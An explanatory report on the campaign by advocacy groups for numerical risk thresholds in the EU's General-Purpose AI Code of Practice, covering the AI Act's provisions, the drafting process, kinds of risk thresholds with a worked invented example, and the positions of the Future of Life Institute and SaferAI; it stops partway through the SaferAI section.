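# Civil-society pressure for numerical risk thresholds in the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

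## The Code of Practice and how it was drafted

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary rulebook for companies that develop large AI models and offer them in the European Union. A group of independent experts wrote it, and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025. The EU's AI Act puts broad duties on these companies, and the Code details how they can meet them. Its third chapter, on safety and security, covers the most advanced models and the large-scale harm they could cause.

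While the experts were writing that chapter, some advocacy groups pressed them to include a numerical limit on acceptable risk that would be the same for every developer, such as a maximum yearly probability of a given catastrophe. The published chapter has no such limit, and each developer defines and justifies its own criteria. This is partly because the law behind the Code left the question open, and partly because of how the drafting worked.

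### What the AI Act asks of the most advanced models

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. It has a chapter on general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can do a wide range of tasks competently and that other firms can build into their own products. The company or body that develops such a model and places it on the EU market is its *provider*. Under Article 53, every provider owes a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. Providers also owe technical documentation, unless the model is free and open-source and poses no systemic risk. Providers of models "with systemic risk" have four further duties under Article 55:

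1. They must evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave).
2. They must assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including the sources of those risks.
3. They must keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models.
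4. They must protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

The dispute over numerical thresholds concerns the second duty. Article 55 requires providers to mitigate risks but does not set the level of risk at which they may stop, so a provider that halves a risk and one that cuts it a thousandfold have both mitigated it.

Article 3 of the Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. A numerical limit would need both quantities, but the definition does not require anyone to express either one as a figure. A description such as "unlikely but catastrophic" fits it as well as "one chance in ten thousand per year of a thousand deaths".

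*Systemic risk* is a narrower term. The risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3 defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the Union market, either through the models' reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, into the products that others build on the model.

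The word "specific" in the Act's definition of systemic risk is hard to interpret. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, point out that older models can also help someone trying to build a chemical or biological weapon, so this category of risk is hardly specific to the newest ones. They conclude that the law must mean the *level* of risk, so that a risk counts as systemic when it is markedly higher in the most advanced models than in the rest. A risk that is roughly the same in old and new models would then fall outside the definition, however high it is. They think this is a mistake in the law. If their reading is right, the Act is also an awkward basis for an absolute ceiling on risk, such as a maximum yearly probability, because its definition depends on how much risk the newest models add rather than on the total.

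The Act does set one prominent numerical threshold, for the amount of computation used to train a model. Under Article 51, a model falls into the systemic-risk class if it has high-impact capabilities or if the Commission designates it as equivalent. The law presumes that a model has those capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, such as multiplying two numbers). The provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks, under Article 52. It can contest the classification by using the model's actual capabilities to show that it poses no systemic risk, as the law blog Technology's Legal Edge explains in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can change the threshold by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation.

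This threshold is based on what went into the model, and it determines only who has to do the risk assessment. It is not a risk threshold, although people could easily mistake it for one. A model far above it may turn out to be acceptably safe and, as Hacker and colleagues argue, a smaller system deep inside critical infrastructure may be dangerous and still fall below it.

The figure also became outdated quickly. *From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025), a brief published a week after the Code, reports that the Code's drafters expected the safety chapter to apply to 5 to 15 providers at any time, while about 33 models already exceeded the compute threshold. The mismatch is smaller than it looks because one company can have several models. By April 2026, observers expected tens of models to cross the threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but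 the Commission had not committed to one, according to Bertuzzi (2026) in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. This precedent is relevant to any proposal to put a number in AI rules, although a threshold based on training operations probably becomes outdated faster than a limit on the probability of harm would.

### Why a code, and what signing it does

European product law usually leaves technical detail to standards bodies. Soder and Prović describe the Code as a bridge because the duties on general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025, but formal standards would have taken years, and companies needed to know how to comply in the meantime.

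Under Article 56, the AI Office is responsible for encouraging and facilitating codes of practice. The article lists what the codes should cover, including the types of systemic risk and the procedures for assessing and managing them, taking account of both their severity and probability. Codes should also contain commitments or measures with "key performance indicators as appropriate". That wording could support including numbers, but "as appropriate" leaves room to omit them.

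The article also set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the code. If the code could not be finished by 2 August 2025, or if the AI Office found it inadequate, the Commission could write common rules itself. Advocates of a common limit might have welcomed that outcome, since providers can decline to sign a code but must follow common rules.

Article 55(2) attaches a "presumption of conformity" to European harmonised standards, the technical standards that standards bodies adopt at the Commission's request. In EU product law, the phrase means that the authorities must treat a product as compliant unless they can show otherwise. The wording for codes is weaker: providers "may rely on" them to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists. Article 53(4) has the same wording for the duties in that article. According to the Code's own statement of objectives, in the unofficial online edition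 by Zacherl (2025), *Code of Practice*, "adherence to the Code does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". Many commentators, including Hacker and colleagues, nevertheless write that a *signatory*, a provider that has signed the Code, enjoys a presumption of conformity.

Signing the Code does not prevent the AI Office from finding that a provider's risk criteria fall short of the law, so the common claim to the contrary is wrong or at best imprecise. A future harmonised standard would therefore carry more legal weight than the Code, and it could still include a numerical limit that was rejected for the Code.

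Signing brings a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty, according to AI Data Analytics Network's *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. A provider that does not sign must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance", and Soder and Prović expect such providers to face closer scrutiny. They call the Code's procedures "quasi-binding", which seems about right.

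Companies can still refuse to sign. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta had declined to sign any of the code as of January 2026, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The drafters therefore needed a text that companies would sign, and any demanding clause could drive some of them away.

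While the Code was being drafted, Article 56(6) allowed the Commission to approve a code by implementing act and give it "general validity within the Union". Had the Commission used this power on a code with a numerical limit, the limit would presumably have mattered to non-signatories as well. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation that the European Parliament and the Council adopted on 8 July 2026, replaced the paragraph with one that keeps the duty to assess codes and publish the result but removes this power.

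Since 2 August 2026, a year after the duties took effect, the Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict their sale and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

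### Who wrote the text and who could comment

The AI Office organised the work and put 13 independent experts in charge of the drafting, as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. One group handled transparency and copyright. The other three covered systemic risk, with one group each for identifying and assessing it, reducing it by technical means, and governing it within companies. A campaign for a limit on acceptable risk was relevant to all three, because such a limit depends on how providers estimate risk and determines when they must add safeguards and who inside the company may approve a release.

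| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 30 July 2024 | The AI Office invites participants and opens a public consultation |
| 25 August 2024 | Applications to take part close |
| 10 September 2024 | The consultation closes |
| 14 November 2024 | First draft |
| 19 December 2024 | Second draft |
| 11 March 2025 | Third draft, with written comments due by 30 March |
| 10 July 2025 | Final text |

The Commission announced in *Participate in the drawing-up of the first General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) that it planned to finish the Code by April 2025. The final text came more than two months after the legal deadline of 2 May.

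The European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024) invited model providers, downstream companies that build on the models, other industry bodies, civil society organisations, rightsholders, academics and independent experts to take part. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) reports that around 1,000 stakeholders did so, including representatives of the member states and observers from inside and outside Europe.

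Advocacy groups could make their case before any text existed, through the public consultation. The consultation covered the classification, assessment and mitigation of systemic risk, and it had a "carte blanche" section for anything else, according to CAIDP's *European AI Office Launches Key Initiatives for Trustworthy General Purpose AI Models*. Groups that had joined the process could then send written comments on the drafts and speak in the working groups, which were open to all participants. They had no say over what the chairs did with their comments. Soder and Prović describe the chairs' task as mediating between the contributions.

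Providers could do all of this too, and they also had their own workshops with the chairs. Member state representatives met the chairs separately, through a steering group of the AI Board, where national governments sit. Civil society had no equivalent until late in the process. In March 2025, after the third draft was out, the Commission wrote that the chairs planned to invite civil society organisations and downstream industry to additional workshops.

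The unequal access has a basis in the Act. Article 56 lets the AI Office invite providers and national authorities "to participate in the drawing-up" of a code, while civil society, industry and academia "may support the process". The AI Office went further and let everyone into the working groups. Soder and Prović see this as an advantage, because traditional standards bodies offer little room for public input and charge participation fees that can keep small organisations out. They also warn of tokenism, where organisers include people for appearances' sake.

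It is hard to tell from the procedure alone how much the separate workshops mattered. Providers met in a much smaller group, while an advocacy group was one of about a thousand participants. Providers were also the only participants whose signatures the Code needed.

The other participants also disagreed among themselves. Hacker and colleagues describe considerable tension over whether "systemic risk" should centre on extreme, society-wide dangers or give equal weight to harms such as discrimination, which are more likely to affect people now. A limit on the probability of catastrophe addresses the extreme dangers. Groups that cared mainly about fundamental rights had to argue for other clauses, with the same chairs and in the same short comment periods.

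Participants had only nineteen days to comment on the third draft, and the Commission had announced that this was the last drafting round. The chairs then worked on the text for more than three months without publishing another draft before the final version. An advocacy group that objected to a change made after March could still raise it in a workshop, if invited, or write to the chairs and the Commission.

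## What a quantitative risk threshold is

Any rule that allows a dangerous activity accepts some risk, even if nobody has written down how much. *Risk tolerance* is how much risk someone is willing to accept, however they express it. A *risk acceptance criterion* is the rule they use to decide whether a given risk is acceptable. If that rule is a number, it is a *quantitative risk threshold*. Some groups wanted the Code to contain such thresholds.

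The basic form is "harm of severity *s* or worse may occur with a probability of at most *p* in a stated period". If *S* stands for the harm that occurs in the period, this becomes:

Pr(*S* ≥ *s*) ≤ *p*

Suppose *s* is a thousand deaths, *p* is one in ten thousand and the period is a year. Then an activity with a one-in-fifty-thousand yearly chance of killing a thousand or more people is acceptable, but one with a one-in-five-thousand chance is not.

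The vocabulary is not fully settled. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 166 experts, defines a risk threshold by the probability and severity of harm, as this report does. But it notes that some scholars treat "risk tolerance", "risk acceptance criteria" and "risk tiers" as mostly synonymous. It also uses "threshold" for a point above which further mitigations become necessary. On that definition, a provider that exceeds the number must add mitigations but need not abandon the model. So a rule also has to specify the consequence of exceeding the number, which could be extra safeguards or a ban on release.

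### One cap, a curve or an average

A single cap is the easiest form of threshold to state, but it leaves the most out. The cap above does not limit accidents that kill 999 people, and it counts an accident that kills a million the same as one that kills a thousand.

A curve deals with this by allowing less probability as severity rises. Civil aviation uses a stepped version. The US Federal Aviation Administration sorts the possible failures of an aircraft's systems by their effects and sets a limit for each class. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, its guidance on the rule, has these figures:

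| Class of failure | Worst effect on people | Allowed probability per flight hour, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Discomfort | 10^-3 |
| Major | Distress, possibly injuries | 10^-5 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | 10^-7 |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10^-9 |

Each limit applies to a single type of failure, so the total chance of a catastrophic failure on an aircraft can be higher than one in a billion per hour.

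A risk threshold can also be a smooth curve. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), the standard treatment of the subject, cites a Dutch safety criterion in which the allowed probability of an accident falls with the square of the number of deaths, so an accident with ten times as many deaths must be a hundred times less likely.

The remaining form is a cap on expected harm, the average harm over many repetitions. US rules for rocket launches set such a cap. An operator may launch only if the expected number of casualties among the public is at most 10^-4, under *§ 450.101 Safety criteria* in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. The eCFR defines expected casualties as the mean number per flight if the operator repeated the flight many times, so the limit amounts to an average of one casualty per ten thousand launches.

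The launch rule also caps the risk to any single member of the public at one in a million per launch. Without this cap, an operator could meet the collective limit while concentrating the risk on a few people. Someone living near the launch pad could then face a one-in-twenty-thousand chance of injury, fifty times the individual limit.

An expected-harm cap does not distinguish between frequent small accidents and rare huge ones with the same expected harm. A one-in-ten chance of one death and a one-in-ten-million chance of a million deaths both come to 0.1 expected deaths. The cap still implies a curve, because if expected harm is at most *h*, the probability of harm of size *s* or more cannot exceed *h*/*s* (Markov's inequality). When the harm is ten times as large, this maximum probability is ten times lower, compared with a hundred times lower under the Dutch criterion. Someone who worries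 most about catastrophes would want the steeper curve, or a separate cap on the worst outcomes as well as the cap on expected harm.

Regulators can also set two thresholds. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that in the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death above 10^-4 per plant per year is "unacceptable" and one below 10^-6 is "broadly acceptable". Between the two, operators have to bring the risk as low as is reasonably practicable, so staying under the upper threshold is not enough on its own.

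### What the number leaves open

A threshold of "one in ten thousand" is meaningless unless it specifies the harm, the period and the point of comparison. Koessler and colleagues list the choices involved in setting a threshold for AI, several of which can change the result from a pass to a fail.

A threshold that covers deaths, injuries and financial losses needs either a separate limit for each or an exchange rate between them. It also matters whether a limit applies to one incident or to a year's total. California's AI safety law, SB-53, counts a risk as catastrophic if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the law's damage figure with an estimate of the damage that AI could add to cybercrime. The law's figure refers to a single incident, while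 the paper's estimate adds up the expected damage from all attacks in a year. A thousand attacks that each cost $1 million would total $1 billion, but none of them would be a catastrophe under the law.

The period a risk threshold covers is easy to choose in aviation or spaceflight, where regulators can count flight hours or launches. AI models have no such natural unit, so a calendar year is the obvious choice. But a 1% chance per year is nearly a 10% chance over ten years, and a model released for anyone to download can stay in use indefinitely.

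Koessler and colleagues also include territory and causation. An EU rule could count only harm inside the EU, or harm anywhere from models sold there. It would also have to define how much a model must contribute to a harm for that harm to count. For example, an attacker might get the decisive step from a model or only use it to translate a manual.

A threshold can apply to each model or to all models together. *Risk Tiers*, a University of Oxford memo by Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025), points out that society accepts risk from all AI companies collectively, while most discussion looks at one company's process at a time. If ten models each reach a limit of one in ten thousand per year, and their risks are independent, the public faces a yearly risk of about one in a thousand. A per-model limit therefore protects people less as the number of models grows. A limit on the total would avoid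 this, but someone would have to divide it among competing companies, and newcomers would presumably want a share.

A limit can apply to the total risk of a harm or only to the part that the model adds, often called *marginal risk*. For misuse, it usually makes more sense to regulate the added part, since criminals attacked computer networks long before language models existed. Measuring added risk requires a baseline, and Ziosi and colleagues found that developers compare a new model with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or a competitor's. If the baseline moves with each release, risk can build up without any single model exceeding its limit. For instance, if each generation increases risk by 5%, the risk roughly doubles after fifteen generations. A fixed baseline, such as the world without generative AI, prevents this but becomes harder to reconstruct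 every year.

Koessler and colleagues recommend defining risk thresholds in absolute rather than relative terms. A relative threshold such as "no more than double the risk" would forbid a rise from one in a billion to three in a billion but permit a rise from 10% to 20%.

Finally, the same model can pass or fail depending on its safeguards and who can use it. Anterola and colleagues multiply their harm estimate by a factor for the type of release. The factor is 1 if the public can use the model over the internet, lower if only vetted customers can, and possibly higher than 1 if anyone can download the model and remove its safeguards. On their assumptions, access controls would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of the public-access level to keep the added damage from cyberattacks below $1 billion a year. They chose many of the inputs for illustration, so the 1.5% figure is useful mainly as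 an example of the method.

### An invented example

In this invented example, a provider wants to release a model that could help people carry out a certain kind of cyberattack. An attack counts as successful if it does at least €10 million of damage. A rule allows a model to add at most 0.1 successful attacks per year, or one every ten years on average.

Each year, 200 people attempt such an attack, once each. To estimate their chances, the provider builds a *risk model*, a step-by-step account of how the harm could come about, with a probability for each step. An attacker has to:

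1. break into the network (50% succeed),
2. move through it unnoticed (20% of those who got in),
3. take over the critical system (10% of those still going),
4. do the damage before the defenders react (50% of the rest).

Multiplying the four gives 0.5%, so 200 attempts lead to one successful attack per year without the AI model. The AI model helps only with the third step, where it raises the success rate from 10% to 16%. The overall chance rises to 0.8%, and 200 attempts now lead to 1.6 successful attacks:

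200 × (0.8% − 0.5%) = 0.6 added attacks per year

An average of 0.6 added attacks per year is six times the cap of 0.1. The provider then adds a safeguard, such as a filter that detects and blocks requests for this kind of help. If the safeguard stops 90% of the added attacks, 0.06 per year remain, which is below the cap, so the model passes. The provider could also express this result as a probability. If the attacks are independent of one another, an average of 0.06 per year means roughly a 6% chance of at least one added attack in a given year.

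Whether a model passes depends on the choices discussed above. If the cap of 0.1 applied to total risk, no model could pass, because there is already one successful attack per year without the model. If ten providers released similar models, each adding 0.06, together they would add 0.6, as much as a single model with no safeguard.

It also depends on estimates that the provider cannot know precisely. Suppose the true rise in the chance of success could be anywhere from 0.05 to 1 percentage point:

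| Rise in chance of success (percentage points) | Added attacks per year, no safeguard | Added attacks per year, with safeguard | Result with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.01 | Passes |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.06 | Passes |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.1 | Exactly at the cap |
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.2 | Fails |

The range runs from a tenth of the cap to twice the cap. Whether the model passes now depends on which estimate the rule uses, which the 0.1 cap does not specify. The model passes if the rule uses the best estimate, but if it uses the upper end of the range, the provider must find a safeguard that stops 95% of the added attacks or withhold the model. A provider can also leave a *safety margin*, an allowance for error between the assessed risk and the level it deems unacceptable. Here the best estimate leaves a margin of 0.04, which is too small for this much uncertainty.

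Other inputs are also doubtful. If the safeguard stops 80% of the added attacks instead of 90%, the best estimate becomes 0.12 and the model fails. The calculation also assumes that the same 200 people try with or without the model. If the model led another 50 to try, 250 attempts at 0.8% would produce two successful attacks, one more than without the model. The 90% safeguard would reduce the added attacks to 0.1, leaving no margin. Anterola and colleagues allow for this by multiplying the number of attempts, the chance of success and the harm per success, once with AI and once without, and taking the difference. There is a separate dispute over whether anyone can estimate such inputs well enough for a real model.

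### Limits that look similar

Several other kinds of limit come up in the same debates, and some of them are numbers too.

The hypothetical model would fall on the same side of a compute threshold, such as the Act's 10^25 operations, whether 200 people or 20,000 wanted to misuse it.

A qualitative risk level, such as "low" or "unacceptable", describes risk in words that people can interpret differently. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) criticizes "meaningful uplift" for this reason. Companies use the phrase for the help a model might give to someone building a biological weapon. One assessor could call a rise from 0.5% to 0.8% meaningful because it is a 60% increase, while another could dismiss it because it is only 0.3 percentage points.

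Words can be more precise than this if someone ties them to numbers. The FAA, for example, defines an "extremely improbable" failure as one that nobody expects in the whole operating life of all aircraft of a type, and gives it a probability of about 10^-9 per flight hour. Even in aviation, the numbers supplement engineering judgment. The FAA treats meeting them as some evidence of compliance, but not necessarily enough.

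A statement can also quantify severity but not probability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of companies' safety policies, discusses one that defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The policy scored 0% on the review's test for fully quantitative risk tolerance, mainly because it gives no probability for any specific risk. Severity alone cannot serve as a limit, because almost any activity has some chance of contributing to a disaster on that scale.

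Benchmark scores are probably the easiest to confuse with risk figures, since they are often percentages. Anterola and colleagues use results from a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack in 2 of 10 attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in 6 of 10, both with a fixed computing budget. A 60% success rate in the simulation does not mean that 60% of real attacks would succeed, and it does not measure how many people would try or what damage they would do. The success rate also rises with the computing budget. Such results can still be used in a risk model, for example to estimate the success rate at one of the steps.

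A target for how well a company follows a process is also different from a risk threshold. The FAA accepts that nobody can test complex aircraft software exhaustively, so manufacturers may instead use "development assurance", a planned and documented way of finding and correcting errors. The process must be more rigorous the worse a malfunction would be. An AI company might similarly aim to complete 95% of its planned safety tests before release, but it could meet that target even if the tests revealed a serious danger. The "key performance indicators" in Article 56 of the AI Act could be targets of this kind, so the phrase does not by itself imply a limit on risk.

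A quantitative threshold does not require proof that a system cannot cause the harm, since any *p* above zero allows some chance of it. Proof that a model cannot help with a certain attack would satisfy a cap on the added risk from that attack, but so would good evidence that the added risk is small. Regulators can also combine a probability limit with an absolute rule. The FAA limits the probability of catastrophic failures and also requires that no single failure be catastrophic, however unlikely it is.

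### The same model under a capability threshold

AI companies mostly use capability thresholds. The *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI companies, describes these as specific capabilities at which a model may pose unacceptable risk without mitigation. Schuett and colleagues warn that some people use the term for the level of ability alone, while others include the safeguards it calls for. Here, a *capability threshold* is a level of model ability that triggers safeguards or a halt, with no stated probability of harm.

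For the invented model, such a threshold might be "the model gives substantial help with taking over critical systems". The provider has testers try the third step of the attack with and without the model. They succeed 16% of the time with it and 10% without. The provider judges this increase to be substantial help, so the rule requires a safeguard.

This is informative, and it is also practical because the provider can run the test before release and an outsider can repeat it. Nobody has to estimate how many attackers there are or how often they succeed today. The provider must apply the safeguard despite the wide range in the table above.

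But the result does not show how much harm to expect. With 20 would-be attackers instead of 200, the model would add 0.06 successful attacks per year and stay under the cap without any safeguard. With 20,000, it would add 60, and even after a 90% safeguard the remaining 6 would be sixty times the cap. The capability test gives the same result in all three cases. It also doesn't show whether a 90% safeguard is enough or the provider needs 99%. Ziosi and colleagues argue more generally that capability thresholds capture the possibility of harm but often leave out outside factors, such as who the attackers are.

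The test can also miss capabilities within its own domain. Caputo and colleagues note that capability tests give only a lower bound on what a model can do, because they measure what testers managed to get out of it. A more skilled or patient attacker might get more.

Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds, because they set the acceptable level of risk directly, but harder to evaluate reliably. The Frontier Model Forum similarly says that risk thresholds could offer a more direct basis for decisions if robust estimation methods become available. Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies use both, defining risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds and then relying mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions about a model.

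In the invented example this means running the calculation backwards. With 200 attackers and a cap of 0.1, the chance of success may rise by at most 0.1/200, or 0.05 percentage points, if there is no safeguard. In the risk model, that corresponds to a rise in the third step from 10% to 11%. With the 90% safeguard, the chance of success may rise by 0.5 percentage points, which corresponds to 20% at the third step. The provider can now write two capability thresholds:

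- If testers succeed more than 11% of the time with the model's help, the model needs the safeguard.
- If they succeed more than 20% of the time, the safeguard is no longer enough, and the provider may not release the model without a better one.

The model, at 16%, falls between the two, so the provider can release it with the safeguard. The risk calculation gave the same answer, but the people deciding on release now only have to look at a test result.

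The method still leaves uncertainty, because the 11% and 20% thresholds are only as reliable as the risk model behind them. The lower threshold is also much harder to test. By the usual statistical conventions, distinguishing a 20% success rate from a 10% one takes about 200 testers in each group, while distinguishing 11% from 10% takes about 15,000. In practice, a provider would have to apply the safeguard well before it could show that the model had crossed the lower threshold.

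The provider gains a reason for each threshold and a way to correct it. If the number of would-be attackers doubles to 400, the two thresholds drop to 10.5% and 15%. The model, still at 16%, then needs a better safeguard even though it hasn't changed. A provider whose rule contained only the words "substantial help" would have had no reason to reassess the model.

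## Which groups asked for numbers, and what they asked for

An advocate who wants numbers in a rulebook for AI may want any of four things. Providers could put figures on their *risk estimates*, their judgments of how probable and how severe a harm is. Each provider could state a numerical limit of its own. All providers could measure risk on the same scale. Or a regulator could set a single limit for everyone. All four can go by the name "risk thresholds", but they would bind a provider in very different ways:

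| Demand | What it would mean in practice (invented figures) |
|---|---|
| Quantified estimates | A provider writes: "We put the yearly chance that this model helps someone kill a thousand people at 1 in 50,000." |
| A limit of the provider's own | A provider writes: "We will not release a model if we put that chance above 1 in 10,000." |
| A common scale | Every provider reports the chance of the same harm over the same period. |
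| A limit set by a regulator | The AI Office decides that no provider may exceed 1 in 10,000. |

Only a limit set by a regulator takes the decision about acceptable risk away from the provider. Publishing a risk estimate, such as 1 in 50,000, doesn't commit a company to any limit, and a company that sets its own limit can choose a lax one or raise it later. A common scale would let outsiders compare companies' limits, but it would still allow one company to stop at 1 in 10,000 and another at 1 in 100.

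A regulator could also set a limit without a number, for instance by banning the release of any model that gives untrained people substantial help with a biological weapon. So a group can have a firm view on whether the limit should be a number without having one on who should set it, or vice versa.

### How much of the lobbying is public

The consultation of summer 2024 drew almost 430 submissions, according to the European Commission's *Industry, academia and civil society contribute to the work* (2024). It closed on 18 September, eight days later than first announced. Respondents filled in a questionnaire and could attach a document. The reply published by Homo Digitalis (2024), a Greek digital-rights group, shows that the questionnaire's headings on systemic risk covered the types of risk, how to identify and assess them, how to reduce them by technical means, and how companies should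 manage them internally. None covered how much risk is acceptable, so a group that wanted a limit had to raise it under another heading or in its attachment.

Some groups later published their comments on the drafts, but many did not, so the lack of a public request is only weak evidence that a group never made one. A claim that a particular group campaigned for a numerical limit in the Code still needs a supporting document, and there are few.

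### The Future of Life Institute

No known document from the Future of Life Institute (FLI) names a figure for the Code or asks the drafters to adopt one. FLI took part in the drafting but does not seem to have published its comments on the drafts. It is the group one would most expect to ask for a common limit, because it is a non-profit, founded in 2014, that works to steer technology away from extreme, large-scale risks, and its head of European policy and research, Risto Uuk, helped shape the AI Act's provisions on general-purpose models and systemic risk.

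Before the Act passed, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) publicly demanded binding rules. Around November 2023, Germany, France and Italy proposed exempting foundation models (an earlier name for roughly the same class as general-purpose AI models) from the Act and relying on codes of conduct. FLI's *Protect the EU AI Act* called such codes "mere guidelines" that companies could interpret selectively or ignore. It cited X, formerly Twitter, which had left the EU's code on disinformation without the Commission being able to stop it.

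FLI wanted mandatory testing of the models themselves, by the company and outsiders, to "determine if the model is suitable for supply in the Single Market". A test of suitability needs a pass mark, so this position implies some limit on risk. FLI did not say who should set the pass mark or whether it should be a number.

The closest thing to a public request for a limit came from research by FLI's staff. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked experts which safety measures would work, and they presented the findings as advice for the EU's guidance to providers. Three of the six authors worked at FLI. Another, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University, also became involved in drafting the Code, though according to the paper the two activities were unrelated. The paper is dated 14 November 2024, the day the first draft of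 the Code came out.

The authors collected possible measures from the literature and tried out a list of 37 on 15 people at an AI safety conference in June 2024. They then cut the list to 27. In August they invited 303 experts to a survey, and 76 completed it. For each measure, the experts rated on a five-point scale whether it would effectively reduce four kinds of systemic risk:

- disruption of critical sectors, such as power or digital infrastructure,
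- harm to democratic processes,
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks,
- harmful bias and discrimination.

They also picked the ten measures they thought would work best together. They were told to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator oversaw it.

One of the 27 measures was "intolerable risk thresholds", which the survey defined as red lines, for risk or for capabilities, set by a third party such as a regulator or standards body. A company would have to monitor its models against the red lines and be ready to halt development and deployment immediately if a model crossed one. That is stricter than many threshold schemes, which only require a company to add safeguards when a model crosses a threshold.

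The paper recommends eight measures, chosen by how strongly experts agreed and how often they put a measure in their top ten. The thresholds are among them:

| Measure | Share of experts who agreed that it would reduce risk (range across the four kinds of risk) |
|---|---|
| Incident reports and sharing of security information | 70–91% |
| Risk assessments before release | 70–86% |
| Independent audits before release | 62–87% |
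| Outside assessment of how companies test | 63–83% |
| Whistleblower protections | 66–75% |
| Risk-focused governance within the company | 59–79% |
| Filtering of inputs and outputs | 51–84% |
| Intolerable risk thresholds | 51–78% |

The thresholds had majority support for every kind of risk, though the majority was narrow for at least one. More than 40% of the experts included the thresholds in their top ten, and 97% considered them technically feasible.

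This is good evidence that Uuk and colleagues wanted somebody other than the provider to set the red line. It is much weaker evidence that they wanted a number, because the red line could be a capability. An expert who wanted to ban any model that can design a new pathogen, without specifying a probability, would have given the same answer as one who wanted a yearly cap on expected deaths. The paper proposes no figure and lists defining intolerable risk thresholds as a subject for future research.

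The percentages also need careful reading. The survey left out costs, so, as the paper notes, an expert could agree that a measure would reduce risk without wanting it. AI safety specialists were the largest group. Roughly four in ten of the experts worked at non-profits and only about six worked in industry, so the companies that would have to stop at a red line were barely represented.

The experts were more hesitant in their written comments than in their ratings. Several doubted that a company facing competitive pressure would halt development. Others thought red lines were hard to define for diffuse harms such as bias or damage to democracy, and easier for weapons or attacks on infrastructure. One worried that thresholds could become a bureaucratic formality.

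The phrase "intolerable risk thresholds" was already in use. As the paper mentions, sixteen leading AI companies had committed in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks with thresholds of this kind, but under those commitments each company sets its own. FLI's researchers used the same phrase for something the companies had not agreed to, which is one reason a group's support for "thresholds" is hard to interpret until it is clear who would set them.

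FLI's next public statement on the Code came on 10 July 2025, a few hours before the final text. *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready* (Caroli and Uuk, 2025) opposed calls from European companies to delay the rules. Laura Caroli, a former fellow at a Washington think tank, and Uuk wrote that the Code was already substantially weaker than earlier versions, and they objected that the drafters had held workshops for model providers alone. They did not list the provisions they wanted to keep or ask for a numerical limit. Much of the article argues that the rules are reasonable and that leading companies already follow many of them, so a complaint about the lack of a cap on risk would have fit poorly.

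FLI also runs artificialintelligenceact.eu, a reference site on the Act, and Uuk writes *The EU AI Act Newsletter*. Both consist mainly of news and explanation. The newsletter's issues from July to December 2025 covered topics including the Code's publication, doubts about whether OpenAI's GPT-5 complied with the Act, and a new tool for whistleblowers. The published summaries of these issues contain no call for thresholds, though by then the Code's text was final or nearly so.

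FLI's documented requests are for mandatory testing and, through its staff's research, for red lines set by a third party. The claim that it also wanted a number in the Code is inferred from its general concern with catastrophic risk. The claim is plausible, and FLI may have asked for a number in unpublished comments, but this is not an established fact.

### SaferAI

The clearest public case for numbers came from SaferAI, a risk management organisation that Siméon Campos founded and runs. It advises governments and companies and rates the companies' safety policies. In early 2025 it published a risk management framework for developers of the most advanced models. As in the invented cyberattack example, the framework starts from a stated risk tolerance and works backward to thresholds for what a model may be able to do and how well its safeguards must work.

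SaferAI's framework starts from a stated risk tolerance. A developer can set that tolerance itself, so it could adopt the framework in full without any regulator setting a limit.

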